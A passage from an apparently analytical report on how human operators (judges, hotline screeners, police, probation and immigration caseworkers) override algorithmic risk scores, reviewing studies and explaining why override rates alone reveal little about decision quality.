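The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate that only about 10 per cent of the people whom judges detained against a recommendation to release would have misbehaved. Even if misconduct is four times as bad as a needless detention, more than 20 per cent would have had to misbehave for these harsh overrides to reduce harm. The true share could be above 20 per cent because of sampling error, but the harsh overrides look harder to defend than the lenient ones.

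The law in this city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so comparing them with the algorithm is fairer than it would be in most courts. The judges may still have had other aims, or cared more about violent crime than about missed appointments. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. They repeated the analysis for groups of defendants defined by race, age, education or seriousness of charge, and in every group at least 74 per cent of judges did worse.

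### What the better judges did differently

When defendants had similar scores, the judges who did well overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues did. The two groups also had similar years of experience, politics and legal training. Police work was the only background that clearly predicted performance, with former police officers 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

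This comparison counts a judge as "better" than the algorithm if her estimated probability of doing worse was below 90 per cent, so some of the "better" judges may not have beaten it. Differences in performance did persist, however. A judge whose misconduct rate exceeded the algorithm's by one point more than expected in the first half of her cases exceeded it by about 0.7 points more than expected in the second half. A court could in principle give more freedom to judges with good records, but Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates are too noisy to identify individual judges reliably, even after more than three years of cases.

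To find the source of the better judges' skill, the researchers trained a program to imitate each group's decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. The two imitations performed almost identically, but the better judges did better than their imitation and the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The difference between the two groups therefore probably came from facts the algorithm did not use.

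Judges could find many of these facts in the written report on each defendant, which also contained the scores. Weaker judges were tougher than the better judges on defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more lenient towards defendants who were charged with violence against an adult or for whom a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, although both did predict misconduct.

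Weaker judges also reacted to cases unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After handling the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, weaker judges released 5.6 percentage points fewer defendants over their next four shifts, while the better judges' release rate barely moved. Usually, a different judge had released the person arrested. The added caution did not noticeably reduce misconduct among released defendants.

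Weaker judges were also about 10 percentage points more likely to require money bail, while better judges more often ordered supervision or conditions concerning drugs and alcohol. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, addiction and financial resources, and less to race.

The better judges' advantage may not have come entirely from better prediction. The supervision or treatment they ordered as conditions of release may have prevented some misconduct, which is a benefit of acting to reduce risk rather than predicting it. A court might keep some of this benefit if it made the algorithm's release recommendations binding but let judges set the conditions.

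Studies in other fields also find that departures from advice are often mistaken. Angelova and colleagues report that Hoffman, Kahn and Li found that hiring managers who frequently overrode a job test made worse hires. Abaluck and colleagues found that most departures from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. But Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know when the guidelines don't fit.

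### How advice protects a judge from blame

A recommendation can change a judge's decision without giving the judge new information. Albright tested this on about 131,000 initial bail decisions in Kentucky from before and after a June 2011 law that recommended bail without money for low and moderate risk levels. About 90 per cent of cases fell into those two levels, but before the law judges set bail without money in only 32 per cent of all cases. To match that rate, the legislature would have had to set its cut-off at 4 points instead of 14.

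After the law took effect, the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants who received lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31 per cent. There was no similar rise for high-risk defendants, who had no new recommendation. But the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so part of the rise could have come from judges who were considering it for the first time.

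Albright estimated how many judges this applied to by looking at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation stays the same. Once judges had to consider the label, being just inside the low band raised the chance of lenient bail by 9.9 percentage points. Before the law, the effect was 2.0 points smaller, or about 80 per cent as large, which suggests that judges were already using the label in about 80 per cent of cases.

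At the boundary between moderate and high risk, the recommendation changes as well as the label. The gap in lenient decisions across this boundary grew by 6.2 percentage points after the law, compared with a base of 16 per cent just above it. Albright allows for the judges who had not used the label before and concludes that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in these marginal cases. Lenient bail also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, even though judges could have learned hardly anything about them from a "low risk" label.

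The proposed explanation is that judges want to avoid blame, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. If the legislature has recommended lenient bail, the judge can point to the recommendation when a released defendant commits a crime. Albright gives the example of a Milwaukee prosecutor. After a defendant out on low bail killed someone, people called for the prosecutor's removal, partly because the bail did not fit the risk assessment.

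The results are consistent with this explanation, but the court records don't measure fear of blame. Some judges may have followed the recommendation because they respected the legislature's view of how much risk to accept. Judges also had to give a reason for departing from it, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. Whatever the motive, a fall in overrides after an agency introduces a recommendation is not evidence that decisions have improved. The Kentucky estimates measure how much the recommendation changed judges' decisions, but not which of the additional lenient decisions were right.

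Removing a recommendation may have a similarly large effect. Albright cites Hausman (2024), who found that release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by half after the agency's system stopped recommending release. The system's predictions changed at the same time, so Hausman could not separate the effects of the two changes.

### Sentencing, where risk is only one aim

Overrides at sentencing are harder to judge because the law lets judges consider more than the risk of another crime. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia's use of risk scores for people convicted of felonies in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024). Judges responded to the scores, but they were systematically lenient towards young defendants, even though young people are more likely to reoffend. This leniency is a mistake if success means less reoffending, but justice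 may require it if a 19-year-old deserves less punishment than a 40-year-old for the same crime.

Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite a 2021 version of the study as finding no effect on racial disparities.

A natural experiment in Maryland comes closer to showing whether judges notice errors, because officials there sometimes miscalculated the sentence that the state's guidelines recommended. Bushway, Owens and Piehl found that these mistaken recommendations influenced the sentences judges gave. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that judges were more likely to accept a recommendation that was mistakenly low for a violent offence, and tended to discount one that was mistakenly high.

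### Wrong scores at the Allegheny hotline

Allegheny County's hotline had a similar accident. After the county introduced its risk model in August 2016, a software fault caused some database queries to wrongly return zero. A family with past child protection contact might therefore appear to have none. Screeners saw the resulting score without knowing about the fault.

De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones screeners had seen. They analysed 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those the county had to investigate by law. Most errors were small, so the displayed score was usually equal or close to the correct one.

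The screeners did respond to the tool. After its introduction, they still sent about 45 per cent of reports for investigation, but their choice of reports changed. Among reports whose correct score placed them under the high-risk protocol, the share sent for investigation rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

Screeners also departed from wrong scores more often than from right ones. They needed a supervisor's approval to close any report displayed as high-risk. They sent 66 per cent of these reports for investigation, but only 57 per cent of those the software had labelled high-risk by mistake. The difference was larger when the score was too low. Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, screeners sent almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher for investigation, compared with about 30 per cent of the others.

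These departures seem to have been useful. Of the reports that screeners sent for investigation with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case on more than half of those that should have scored higher, compared with 15 per cent of the others. Investigators never saw the score, so they were not just agreeing with it.

However, the screeners may not have noticed anything wrong with the scores. They had the caller's account and could look up the family's correct history in the county's database. A screener who relied on those and gave the score little weight would have investigated more of the families whose risk was underestimated, without suspecting a fault. The result is the same for a family at risk, but an agency that wants staff to report faults can't assume they will recognise one.

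The protection was also incomplete, because screeners still sent 57 per cent of the wrongly flagged reports for investigation. Before the tool was introduced, they had sent genuinely high-scoring reports for investigation at about the same rate. Some of the wrongly flagged families may have warranted investigation anyway, since many of the errors were small, but the false warning probably led to some needless visits. The researchers found no clear sign that screeners corrected scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

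The recalculated scores are an imperfect standard. The county's records change as a case develops, for example when staff identify a different person as the perpetrator, so a few of the "correct" scores may reflect facts that nobody knew at the time. More importantly, a correct score is only what the model should have displayed, and it may still be a poor forecast for a particular child.

All the screeners in the early data had learned to read records without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether later recruits would do as well. Lingwei Cheng and Chouldechova compared workers by experience in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022). Less experienced workers' decisions were more closely aligned with the risk scores than those of senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool existed. Senior workers were also far more likely than less experienced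 workers to send reports with the same score for investigation.

Newcomers' closer agreement with the score fits the worry that agencies will lose the skill of working without one as experienced staff leave. It doesn't prove that this is happening, because newcomers could have been using good advice well. Senior workers may also have handled different reports or cared more about missing a child in danger. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare how the two groups responded to scores that were wrong.

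### Racial gaps measured from two starting points

People who override a system can widen racial gaps if they correct its errors unevenly, even when they catch many of them. Two studies of Allegheny appear to disagree about who narrowed the gap between Black and white children.

In a 2023 draft, Rittenhouse and colleagues compared the county's decisions before and after it introduced the tool. Before the change, reports involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. The tool narrowed the gap by 2.0 points, or 19 per cent. Among reports with the same score and similar allegations, it narrowed a 5.9-point gap by 2.7 points, or 46 per cent. The gap narrowed most at the highest scores, apparently because the county started investigating more high-scoring white children.

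Later in the process, the gap between Black and white children in investigated families also shrank, by 5 to 6 percentage points for the chance of an open case and by about 3 points for removals from home. The researchers attribute these declines to a change in the mix of families who reached the investigators. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who used data from only the first 17 months after the launch, found that the screening gap narrowed slightly but not significantly.

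In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues credited workers with reducing the racial gap in investigation rates. They estimated that the gap would have been 20 percentage points if decisions had followed the algorithm alone, and found that it was 9 points when workers made the decisions. In interviews, workers said they considered the whole case and adjusted for information that was unavailable to the algorithm.

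These findings are compatible because they use different baselines. Rittenhouse and colleagues compare workers who have the tool with workers who don't, while Cheng and colleagues compare workers who have the tool with the tool alone. Workers using the tool could easily have a smaller racial gap than both workers without it and the tool alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison with the tool alone is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to make the decisions. That is a fair point about how the tool has been used, but the theoretical comparison is the relevant one for a county considering making the scores binding.

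The 46 per cent figure also depends on the score measuring risk equally well for both groups. The model predicts removals, so if past caseworkers and judges were too quick to remove Black children, two families with the same score may not pose the same danger. A smaller gap isn't automatically better for children either, and Rittenhouse and colleagues don't claim it is.

Overrides had the opposite effect in Kentucky. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019), as described by De-Arteaga and colleagues, found that the racial gap grew after the 2011 law. Judges overrode low and moderate risk levels more often for Black defendants, and judges in whiter counties followed the lenient recommendations more closely. In the mid-Atlantic city, about a third of judges had smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm did among defendants equally likely to misbehave. Judges who were more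 accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer, so there was no general trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

### A score that appeared only in the morning

Teams in another large county, in the western United States, meet each morning and afternoon to decide which reports to investigate. When the county launched a risk model in December 2021, a software limit let only the morning teams see the score. Haim and Vaithianathan used this accident in a study of about 130,000 records from October 2020 to September 2023, each linking one child to one report.

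The researchers found modest effects. Teams with access to the score sent fewer low-risk reports for investigation, but the effect faded even as teams consulted the tool more often. They suggest that staff may have absorbed the tool's lessons, or may have kept opening it while paying less attention to what it showed, but the records don't show which.

The abstract and the regression tables show that investigation rates for low-risk reports fell, although one sentence in the results attributes the effect to a rise in those rates. With full controls, using the tool was associated with a fall of about 9 percentage points. Having the tool available, whether or not the team used it, was associated with a fall of about 4 points, which may be due to chance. The regressions with full controls do not show the shift from formal investigations to a milder kind of assessment that the abstract describes.

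The evidence is weaker than the total number of records suggests, because the main regressions on investigation use only 6,845 and 22,792 of them. The county also had no reliable session times from before the launch, so nobody can check whether morning and afternoon teams already made different decisions. They may well have, because they received different kinds of report. After the launch, morning teams sent 48 per cent of reports for investigation and afternoon teams 37 per cent, the opposite of what one would expect if the score restrained the morning teams.

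The tool showed each score with a colour, and the researchers also compared reports just above and below the points where the colour changed. Most colour changes had no clear effect, but a change from orange to red led to more investigations, including more formal ones, even though the county had not told teams what to do about a red score. As with Kentucky's bail recommendations, the way an agency presents a prediction may push operators towards a decision even when the prediction has hardly changed.

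### Why bail judges look worse than call screeners

Most bail judges did worse than their algorithm, while Allegheny's hotline screeners corrected many of their algorithm's errors. The studies tested different things, so this contrast doesn't show that courts should restrict overrides and hotlines should encourage them.

| | Bail judges | Allegheny screeners |
|---|---|---|
| Information beyond the score | Mainly a written report on the defendant | The caller's account and the county's database |
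| Kind of error in the system | A poor forecast from correct facts | A score calculated from wrong facts |
| What an override required | Nothing beyond the judge's decision | A supervisor's approval to close a high-risk report |
| Test of a good decision | Misconduct among released defendants | Agreement with the recalculated score |

The most important difference between the Allegheny and bail studies is the test each used. A screener who worked out the model's correct score by hand and followed it would have passed the Allegheny test perfectly, even if the model was bad at predicting harm. The bail study tested whether judges could improve on a model that was working as intended, which is much harder. When Haim and Vaithianathan compared teams' decisions with later removals from home, they found that the decisions did not predict removals and that a rule based on the score would have done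 better. By this standard, which is closer to the one for bail judges, child protection workers don't look especially skilled. But besides predicting removals, they have to decide whether a visit would help and whether the allegation meets the legal threshold.

Information also explains part of the difference. The mid-Atlantic judges generally made up their minds from the report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions, so they had less chance than a hotline screener to learn something new. Their results are weak evidence about what judges could do with longer hearings, although the judges who performed worse made poor use of the extra facts they already had.

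Supervisor review may have filtered out some bad overrides in Allegheny, but De-Arteaga and colleagues could not separate the supervisors' contribution from the screeners'. Haim and Vaithianathan argue that team discussion makes a score less likely to effectively determine the decision, but they had no individual screeners to compare with the teams.

The hotline study also reports averages across all screeners. If a few experienced screeners made most of the useful corrections, as a minority of judges did in the bail study, the average would not show it, and a county could lose most of the benefit when those screeners left.

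Operators therefore probably have the greatest advantage where they can check a fact, such as a misattributed jail record, that a supervisor can then confirm in a minute. A judge who has the same facts as the algorithm but feels that a defendant will flee is relying on her own prediction, and most judges in the bail study predicted less accurately than the algorithm.

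## What override rates show and what they hide

Few agencies have a court rota or a software fault that lets them test whether their operators' overrides are right. Nearly all keep a log of decisions, though, and the easiest figure to take from it is the override rate, the share of recommendations or defaults that operators depart from. A low rate alone is not enough to show that staff rubber-stamp the system, nor a high one that they ignore it.

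### What counts as an override

Suppose a hotline receives 1,000 reports in a month. The software sets a high-risk default of "investigate" for 200 of them and a low-risk default of "close" for 300, and shows only a score for the other 500. Supervisors close 50 of the 200 and investigate 60 of the 300. The override rate is then 25 per cent for the high-risk default, 20 per cent for the low-risk default, 22 per cent for all reports with a default and 11 per cent for all reports. An office could publish the 11 per cent figure if it were accused of ignoring its software, or the 25 per cent figure if it were accused of obeying it.

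The rate also depends on who may override and in which direction. In Allegheny, only a supervisor can close a report under the high-risk protocol. If screeners asked to close 80 of the 200 high-risk reports and supervisors agreed to 50, a log of final decisions would contain 50 overrides, although screeners disagreed with the software 80 times. Where operators can raise a risk level but not lower it, an operator who thinks the level is too high has to leave it alone, and her decision is logged as agreement.

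Finally, the log has to record whether the operator saw the output before deciding. Under one arrangement that Hampshire and Thames Valley Police plan for a domestic abuse tool, the supervising officer will see the tool's risk grade as she finalises her own. If the two grades match, she may have reached hers independently or changed it to fit. In cases where the Dane County judge had not seen the recommendation, seven out of ten bail decisions still matched it, so the system may have little influence even when the rate of agreement is high.

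### Two offices with the same rate

Two hypothetical offices each handle 1,000 cases. In each office, the system recommends one of two decisions per case and is wrong 150 times, and staff override 100 recommendations. In the first office, 80 of the overridden recommendations were wrong and 20 were right, so staff leave 70 of the system's errors in place and add 20 of their own. In the second, only 15 were wrong, the number expected if staff overrode at random.

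| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Share of overrides that were corrective | 80% | 15% |
| Share of system errors caught | 53% | 10% |
| Share of correct recommendations overruled | 2% | 10% |
| Wrong decisions after overrides | 90 | 220 |
| Wrong decisions if staff had accepted everything | 150 | 150 |

The second office would have done better by never overriding. In general, if the system makes *E* errors and operators override *n* recommendations, of which *c* were wrong, the number of wrong decisions is

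*E* + *n* − 2*c*.

If an agent makes 150 errors and operators override it 100 times, the final number of errors can be anywhere from 50 to 250, depending on how many of the overrides were correct. If one kind of error does more harm than the other, the agency also has to count the overrides in each direction separately.

The override rate does set limits on how well operators can have done. An office that overrides 10 recommendations out of 1,000 can have caught at most 10 of the 150 errors. One that overrides 400 must have overruled at least 250 correct recommendations. An agency that knows roughly how often its system is wrong can therefore learn from a very low or very high rate.

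### Allegheny's supervisors

The best-known override figure in child protection comes from the first year or so of Allegheny's tool. *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein et al., 2018) examined 11,157 referrals that the county had screened since the tool's launch in August 2016. The county called any referral scoring 18 or more a "mandatory screen-in", but supervisors could still close it, and did so nearly one time in four. Some supervisors did this more often than others. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services repeated the figure in 2024 without giving a newer rate.

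This is good evidence against rubber-stamping. Before running the tool, screeners had to rate the risk to the child and the immediate threat to the child's safety, each on a three-point scale. The county's decisions followed those ratings much more closely than they followed the score. Even at the lowest scores, staff sent more than a quarter of referrals for investigation.

It is much harder to tell whether the overrides were right. Chouldechova and colleagues tested a close copy of the model on past investigations. Among children with the top score of 20, about half of the Black children and 30 per cent of the white children went into foster care within two years. Since at least half of the children with that score stayed at home, supervisors could have closed a quarter of the high-scoring referrals without closing any that would have led to a removal, but they could also have closed the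 most dangerous ones.

The researchers had difficulty explaining the overrides. A change in state law had created a statewide hotline, and the county had not integrated the tool well into how it handled those calls. They also suggested that the model might have become less accurate in use, which would justify some overrides. The software fault that De-Arteaga and colleagues later analysed affected scores in the same period, so some supervisors may have been overruling incorrect scores.

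An override rate also doesn't show what staff would have done without the default. According to the county's 2024 paper, screeners closed one in four of the highest-risk referrals before the tool was introduced. If that group resembles the later mandatory screen-ins, the default changed very little. De-Arteaga and colleagues' figures suggest that it changed more, since the share of high-scoring reports sent for investigation rose from 58 to 71 per cent. The starting points differ, probably because the two sources define the group differently. To interpret its override rate, an agency needs the same count from before the launch, using the same definition of a high-risk case.

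### Spanish police and the VioGén tool

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer answers a questionnaire, and the software adds up the weighted answers and assigns a risk level, which the officer can raise. The woman's protection depends on the final level, ranging from occasional discreet checks by officers at the lowest levels to an alarm button at the highest.

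Eticas Foundation's *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that officers keep the automatic result in 95 per cent of cases, and concludes that the system in effect decides who gets protection. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces the figure to a 2014 study, so it is poor evidence about what officers do now. Better data may be hard to get because, according to a New York Times report reposted by the AI Incident Database, the Spanish government has not released comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness and has refused an outside audit of the algorithm.

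Even if the 95 per cent still holds, it doesn't establish that the software decides. Officers may mostly have agreed because the level was right. They also supply the answers, so an officer who believes a woman is in danger can resolve a doubtful question in that direction and get a higher level without overriding anything. The figure does limit how many of the software's errors officers could have corrected. If the software set the level too low in 20 cases out of 100, officers who changed five could have corrected no more than a quarter of those errors. Eticas Foundation also found that 45 per cent of cases received a level of "unappreciated" risk, meaning that the assessment detected no particular danger. The most important figure for a protection tool is how many of those cases officers should have raised to a higher level, and the override rate doesn't provide it.

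Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024) quotes press reporting on an error that an override rate leaves out. In Madrid in 2022, an officer entered answers to 35 yes-or-no questions about Lobna Hemid, and the software rated her at low risk. The police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. Her attacker left jail the next day, and seven weeks later he killed her and then himself. Because the police accepted the rating, her case is logged as an agreement, and a police force that reviewed only its overrides would miss it. Her death alone doesn't prove that the rating was unreasonable on the evidence that night, because some women in any low-risk group will be attacked.

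### The Home Office tool for immigration cases

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which immigration action a caseworker should consider next. The caseworker accepts or rejects each recommendation. ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the UK's information regulator on a freedom of information request, quotes the department as saying that it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections and encourages staff to reject a recommendation if the action isn't appropriate.

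Privacy International, a campaign group, examined documents the department had disclosed and found features that favour acceptance. Officials have to explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group argues that, with demanding targets and large backlogs, officials may accept recommendations because that is less work than examining them critically.

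These accounts are compatible, since a department can pressure its staff to finish cases without setting a target for how many recommendations they accept. The explanation requirement is the stronger part of the criticism, because it adds work to only one of the two answers. The longer period for changing a rejection is harder to interpret. It might make an unsure caseworker more willing to reject a recommendation, because she can reconsider, or it might give a manager more time to talk her out of the rejection.

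An acceptance rate for IPIC would be hard to interpret. According to the Home Office, accepting a recommendation has no effect until somebody also enters the action in the main casework system. A caseworker who accepts and then enters nothing has overridden the tool in practice, but the rate would include her decision as an agreement. The tool also returns cases in order of priority, so if it wrongly ranks a case near the bottom, the caseworker may never see a recommendation she could reject. Approval rates for AI agents have the same gap, because a person can't refuse an action that the agent failed to propose.

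Chiusi (2026) still describes the tool as opaque in *Automated Discrimination*, a report for the Open Rights Group, and complains that officials redact what they disclose. The Home Office says it withholds parts of its guidance because migrants could learn how to keep their cases from getting priority, and the regulator accepted this reason. But it would hardly apply to a yearly count of acceptances and rejections, which would reveal nothing about how the tool ranks cases.

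### Probation officers who raise the risk level

Probation offers better evidence on the quality of overrides. Most people under supervision live in the community whatever risk level an officer assigns them, so researchers can see who is arrested again. In *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) studied 259,571 people under US federal supervision who were first assessed between August 2012 and July 2017. The assessment covers 15 risk factors and gives a score from 0 to 18, which places each person in one of four risk levels, from low to high.

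Officers changed the level for 10.6 per cent of people. Roughly half of these changes came under policies for particular groups, mainly people convicted of sex offences. The rest were discretionary, and the officer had to write a full justification. A supervisor had to approve every override. Based on the study's counts, about 99 per cent of overrides raised the level.

Cohen and colleagues measured accuracy with the AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen person who was rearrested within two years had a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person who wasn't, with a tie counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The figures below cover only the people whose level an officer changed.

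| Type of override | People | AUC of the original level | AUC after the override |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Sex-offence policy | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policy | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The large fall for sex-offence overrides is nearly automatic. Officers moved 93 per cent of these people into the highest level, and a level that nearly everyone shares can't distinguish those who will be rearrested from those who won't. The smaller fall for discretionary overrides is better evidence about officers' judgment. A quarter of the justifications mentioned substance abuse and a tenth mentioned criminal history. The assessment had already counted both, so officers may have been counting them twice, as people do in Amin and colleagues' model.

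Closer supervision may have prevented some of the crimes that officers foresaw, so a good override could look like a mistake. Cohen and colleagues reply to this objection that the overall rearrest rate was 15.0 per cent under both the original and the adjusted levels. That doesn't answer it, because both calculations cover the same people and so had to give the same overall rate.

An earlier study of 58,524 federal assessments, which Cohen and colleagues summarise, found that people whose risk level officers had changed were rearrested about as often as others who started at the same level. If officers had recognised extra danger, the people they moved up should have been rearrested more often, unless supervision offset the difference. It may have, though closer supervision can also lead to more arrests because officers notice more.

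Rearrest for any offence is also a narrow test. An officer may closely supervise a person convicted of rape because another rape would be terrible, even if it is unlikely, but the AUC counts that crime the same as a shoplifting charge. The study is strong evidence that overrides did not improve predictions of rearrest, but weaker evidence that the extra supervision was wasted.

Cohen and colleagues also review Canadian studies of similar tools, in which override rates varied enormously.

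| People assessed | Share overridden | Direction | Predictive accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,905 people convicted of sex crimes | 35.1% | Mostly upward | Fell |
| 24,245 people convicted of other crimes | 15.1% | Mostly upward | Fell |
| 204 young people with sexual offences | 74% | All upward | Fell |
| 184 young people with other offences | 41.6% | All upward | Fell |
| 3,646 people on probation or released from custody | 6.5% | 61% downward | Fell among those overridden |

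In Ohio, staff overrode the tool for 7 per cent of 11,008 young people. Accuracy fell slightly, but the fall could be due to chance. Low override rates were not reliably associated with good overrides in these studies. Overrides also did not improve accuracy in the one sample where most of them lowered the level.

### Why the rate can change when judgment does not

Suppose the two offices each start requiring a written reason for every override, and overrides fall from 100 to 60 in both. If staff drop overrides at random, depending on how busy the day is, the first office catches 48 errors instead of 80, and its wrong decisions rise from 90 to 114. The second catches nine instead of 15, but it also overrules far fewer correct recommendations, so its wrong decisions fall from 220 to 192. The same drop in the override rate makes decisions worse in the first office and better in the second,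 even though nobody's judgment has changed.

The overrides staff give up may not be random. If the form deters only those who aren't sure, the overrides that remain will be better. In the first office, staff could drop all 20 of their mistaken overrides and 20 of their good ones and still end with 90 wrong decisions. This effect depends on how much time operators have. According to Allegheny's 2024 paper, some screeners were reluctant to do the extra work required to disagree with the tool. On a busy shift, a form may deter operators who are sure of their facts as easily as those who aren't.

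Requiring approval for overrides similarly lowers the rate, but doesn't guarantee a low one. Officials using Catalonia's RisCanvi tool need approval to change its score, and they disagree with the score 3.2 per cent of the time. US federal probation officers also needed a supervisor's approval, and a written justification for discretionary changes, yet they overrode more than three times as often. The policy on sex offences accounts for much of the difference, because it gave officers an accepted reason to depart from the score. Without that policy's overrides, the federal rate would have been about 6 per cent.

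Fear of blame can push overrides in one direction. Of the roughly 22,000 people whom the federal tool placed at the highest level, officers moved only 33 to a lower level. Nobody measured what the officers feared, but we would expect this pattern if lenient mistakes bring more blame than harsh ones. A single override rate hides the pattern, which becomes visible only when an agency publishes separate rates for raising and lowering the level.

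Once managers set a target for the override rate, staff can meet it without changing any outcomes. Riley describes pretrial officers who quietly alter the answers behind a score, and a target would give them another reason to do so. The agency can also change the rate by changing the recommendation. After the US immigration detention tool stopped recommending release, detaining someone it would once have recommended releasing no longer counted as an override.

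### Better measures and their costs

The easiest improvement is to compare operators with each other. The log already contains the data, and an analyst could produce the comparison in a few days. Large differences between people who handle similar cases mean that a family's treatment depends on who is on shift. In small samples, however, differences can arise by chance. If every supervisor would close 25 per cent of high-risk reports in the long run, one who sees 40 of them will close ten on average but could easily close five or 15. The comparison also requires that operators receive similar cases and decide separately, and Chouldechova and colleagues warn that Allegheny's screeners and supervisors work in the same place and influence each other's decisions. Even a fair comparison can't identify which of two supervisors is right.

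Recording the operator's judgment before she sees the output takes a minute or so per case, and Allegheny's screeners were already doing it in the tool's first year. The record lets the agency distinguish cases where the operator would have agreed with the system anyway from cases where she agreed because of its output. The agency has to lock the entry in the log, because an operator who can edit her first answer will be tempted to make it match the output.

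Following up overridden cases takes little staff time where the agency already holds the outcome records, but a county that predicts removal within two years has to wait two years for the results. It should then compare overridden cases with others that had the same score, as the earlier federal probation study did. Otherwise it will mistake the difficulty of the cases for the quality of the overrides. Closed reports are the hardest to follow, because the county sees what happens only if somebody reports the family again. Before Allegheny introduced the tool, 53 per cent of the children whose referrals it had closed were reported again within two years, but the absence of a new report is weak evidence that a child was safe.

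To estimate what share of system errors its operators catch and what share of correct outputs they overrule, an agency needs someone to decide the right answer in a random sample of cases, including those where the operator agreed with the system. In a sample of 200 cases from either of the offices above, about 30 recommendations would be wrong. The first office would have caught about 16 of its 30 and the second about three. That difference is large enough to tell the offices apart, although the true share of errors the first office catches could be from about 35 to 70 per cent. Chouldechova and colleagues note that reading the full history of everyone named on a hotline call can take hours. At two hours a case, reviewing 200 cases would take one experienced reviewer ten weeks.

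The reviewer must not see the recommendation or the operator's decision, or she may follow one of them. Her verdict is still an opinion, so a second reviewer should repeat some of the cases to check how often the two agree. The Home Office draws random samples every year, but says it uses them to check IPIC's data and rules. Those checks could show how often the recommendations are wrong, but not how often caseworkers notice.

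If an agency plants errors itself, it knows which scores are wrong and can measure how often operators catch them. It could add invented cases to the queue, each with a score calculated from someone else's jail record, and count how many operators object. Allegheny's software fault was an accidental test of this kind, on real families. A deliberate test needs people to write convincing files and a safeguard that stops any test case before an investigator sets out, and it takes operators away from real calls. With 40 planted errors, the estimated share caught would be accurate to within about 15 percentage points. The method works only for errors that leave some trace an operator could find. When the facts are correct but the forecast is poor, the agency still has to wait for outcomes or pay for reviews.

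## Fieldwork with caseworkers, call screeners and police

A reviewer may be able to tell whether an operator was right to override the software, but the log rarely shows why the operator disagreed. It also omits choices operators make before the software produces anything, such as how to answer an ambiguous question on a form. To study both, researchers have recorded meetings, interviewed staff and spent months inside agencies. Interviewees may describe how they would like to work rather than how they do, and people may speak differently in a meeting they know is being recorded. Most of these studies also cover a single agency, so they are better at showing that something happens than how often it happens.

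### How Douglas County teams talked about the score

The closest record of operators using a score comes from the Douglas County trial. The county filmed 52 team meetings for *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026), and 41 of the recordings were usable. The transcripts cover 207 referrals, and the team could see a risk score for a randomly chosen subset of them.

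Teams in Douglas County spent about 12 minutes on each referral. They looked up the family's history, read the new report and discussed it, and opened the score only after reaching a first view. They mostly kept to that view, whereas people who judged first in Agudo and colleagues' experiment still became less sure after seeing a wrong rating.

When the score matched the team's view, someone would say it "sounds about right" and the team would move on. Eiermann and colleagues never saw a team question a score it agreed with. If both the team and the tool had underestimated the danger in a family, the team would therefore not have reconsidered the case.

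Teams ignored scores in the middle of the scale. One team that couldn't decide whether to investigate opened the score, found an 8 and still couldn't decide. A worker on another referral called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed how likely children with each score were to be removed from home within two years, but the teams discussed only the score. The percentage would have been more informative, because the scale ranks children and a score at its midpoint does not mean an even chance of removal. Even at 20, the chance was only 35 per cent, and below 9 it was under 5 per cent. The researchers never saw a team agree on a percentage above which it would investigate.

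Teams spent the most time discussing scores that contradicted their own judgment, and workers usually looked for a flaw in the tool. Some of their explanations were sound. One team thought a score was too high because it reflected old allegations against a biological parent, when the child was staying overnight with a new step-parent instead. Teams also justified closing four referrals because the families already had a social worker or the parents had been referred to a substance abuse counsellor. The tool lacked this information, which bears directly on whether another visit would help.

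Other explanations were weaker. One worker thought a score was low because the family's record contained only a drink-driving charge, but the tool did not use parents' criminal records. Another team closed a referral with a score of 19 because the family's problems were in the past and the county had already investigated them. That may have justified not visiting again, but it did not cast doubt on the forecast, because the tool uses past problems to predict removal. The study did not follow the children, so it cannot show which of these decisions turned out well.

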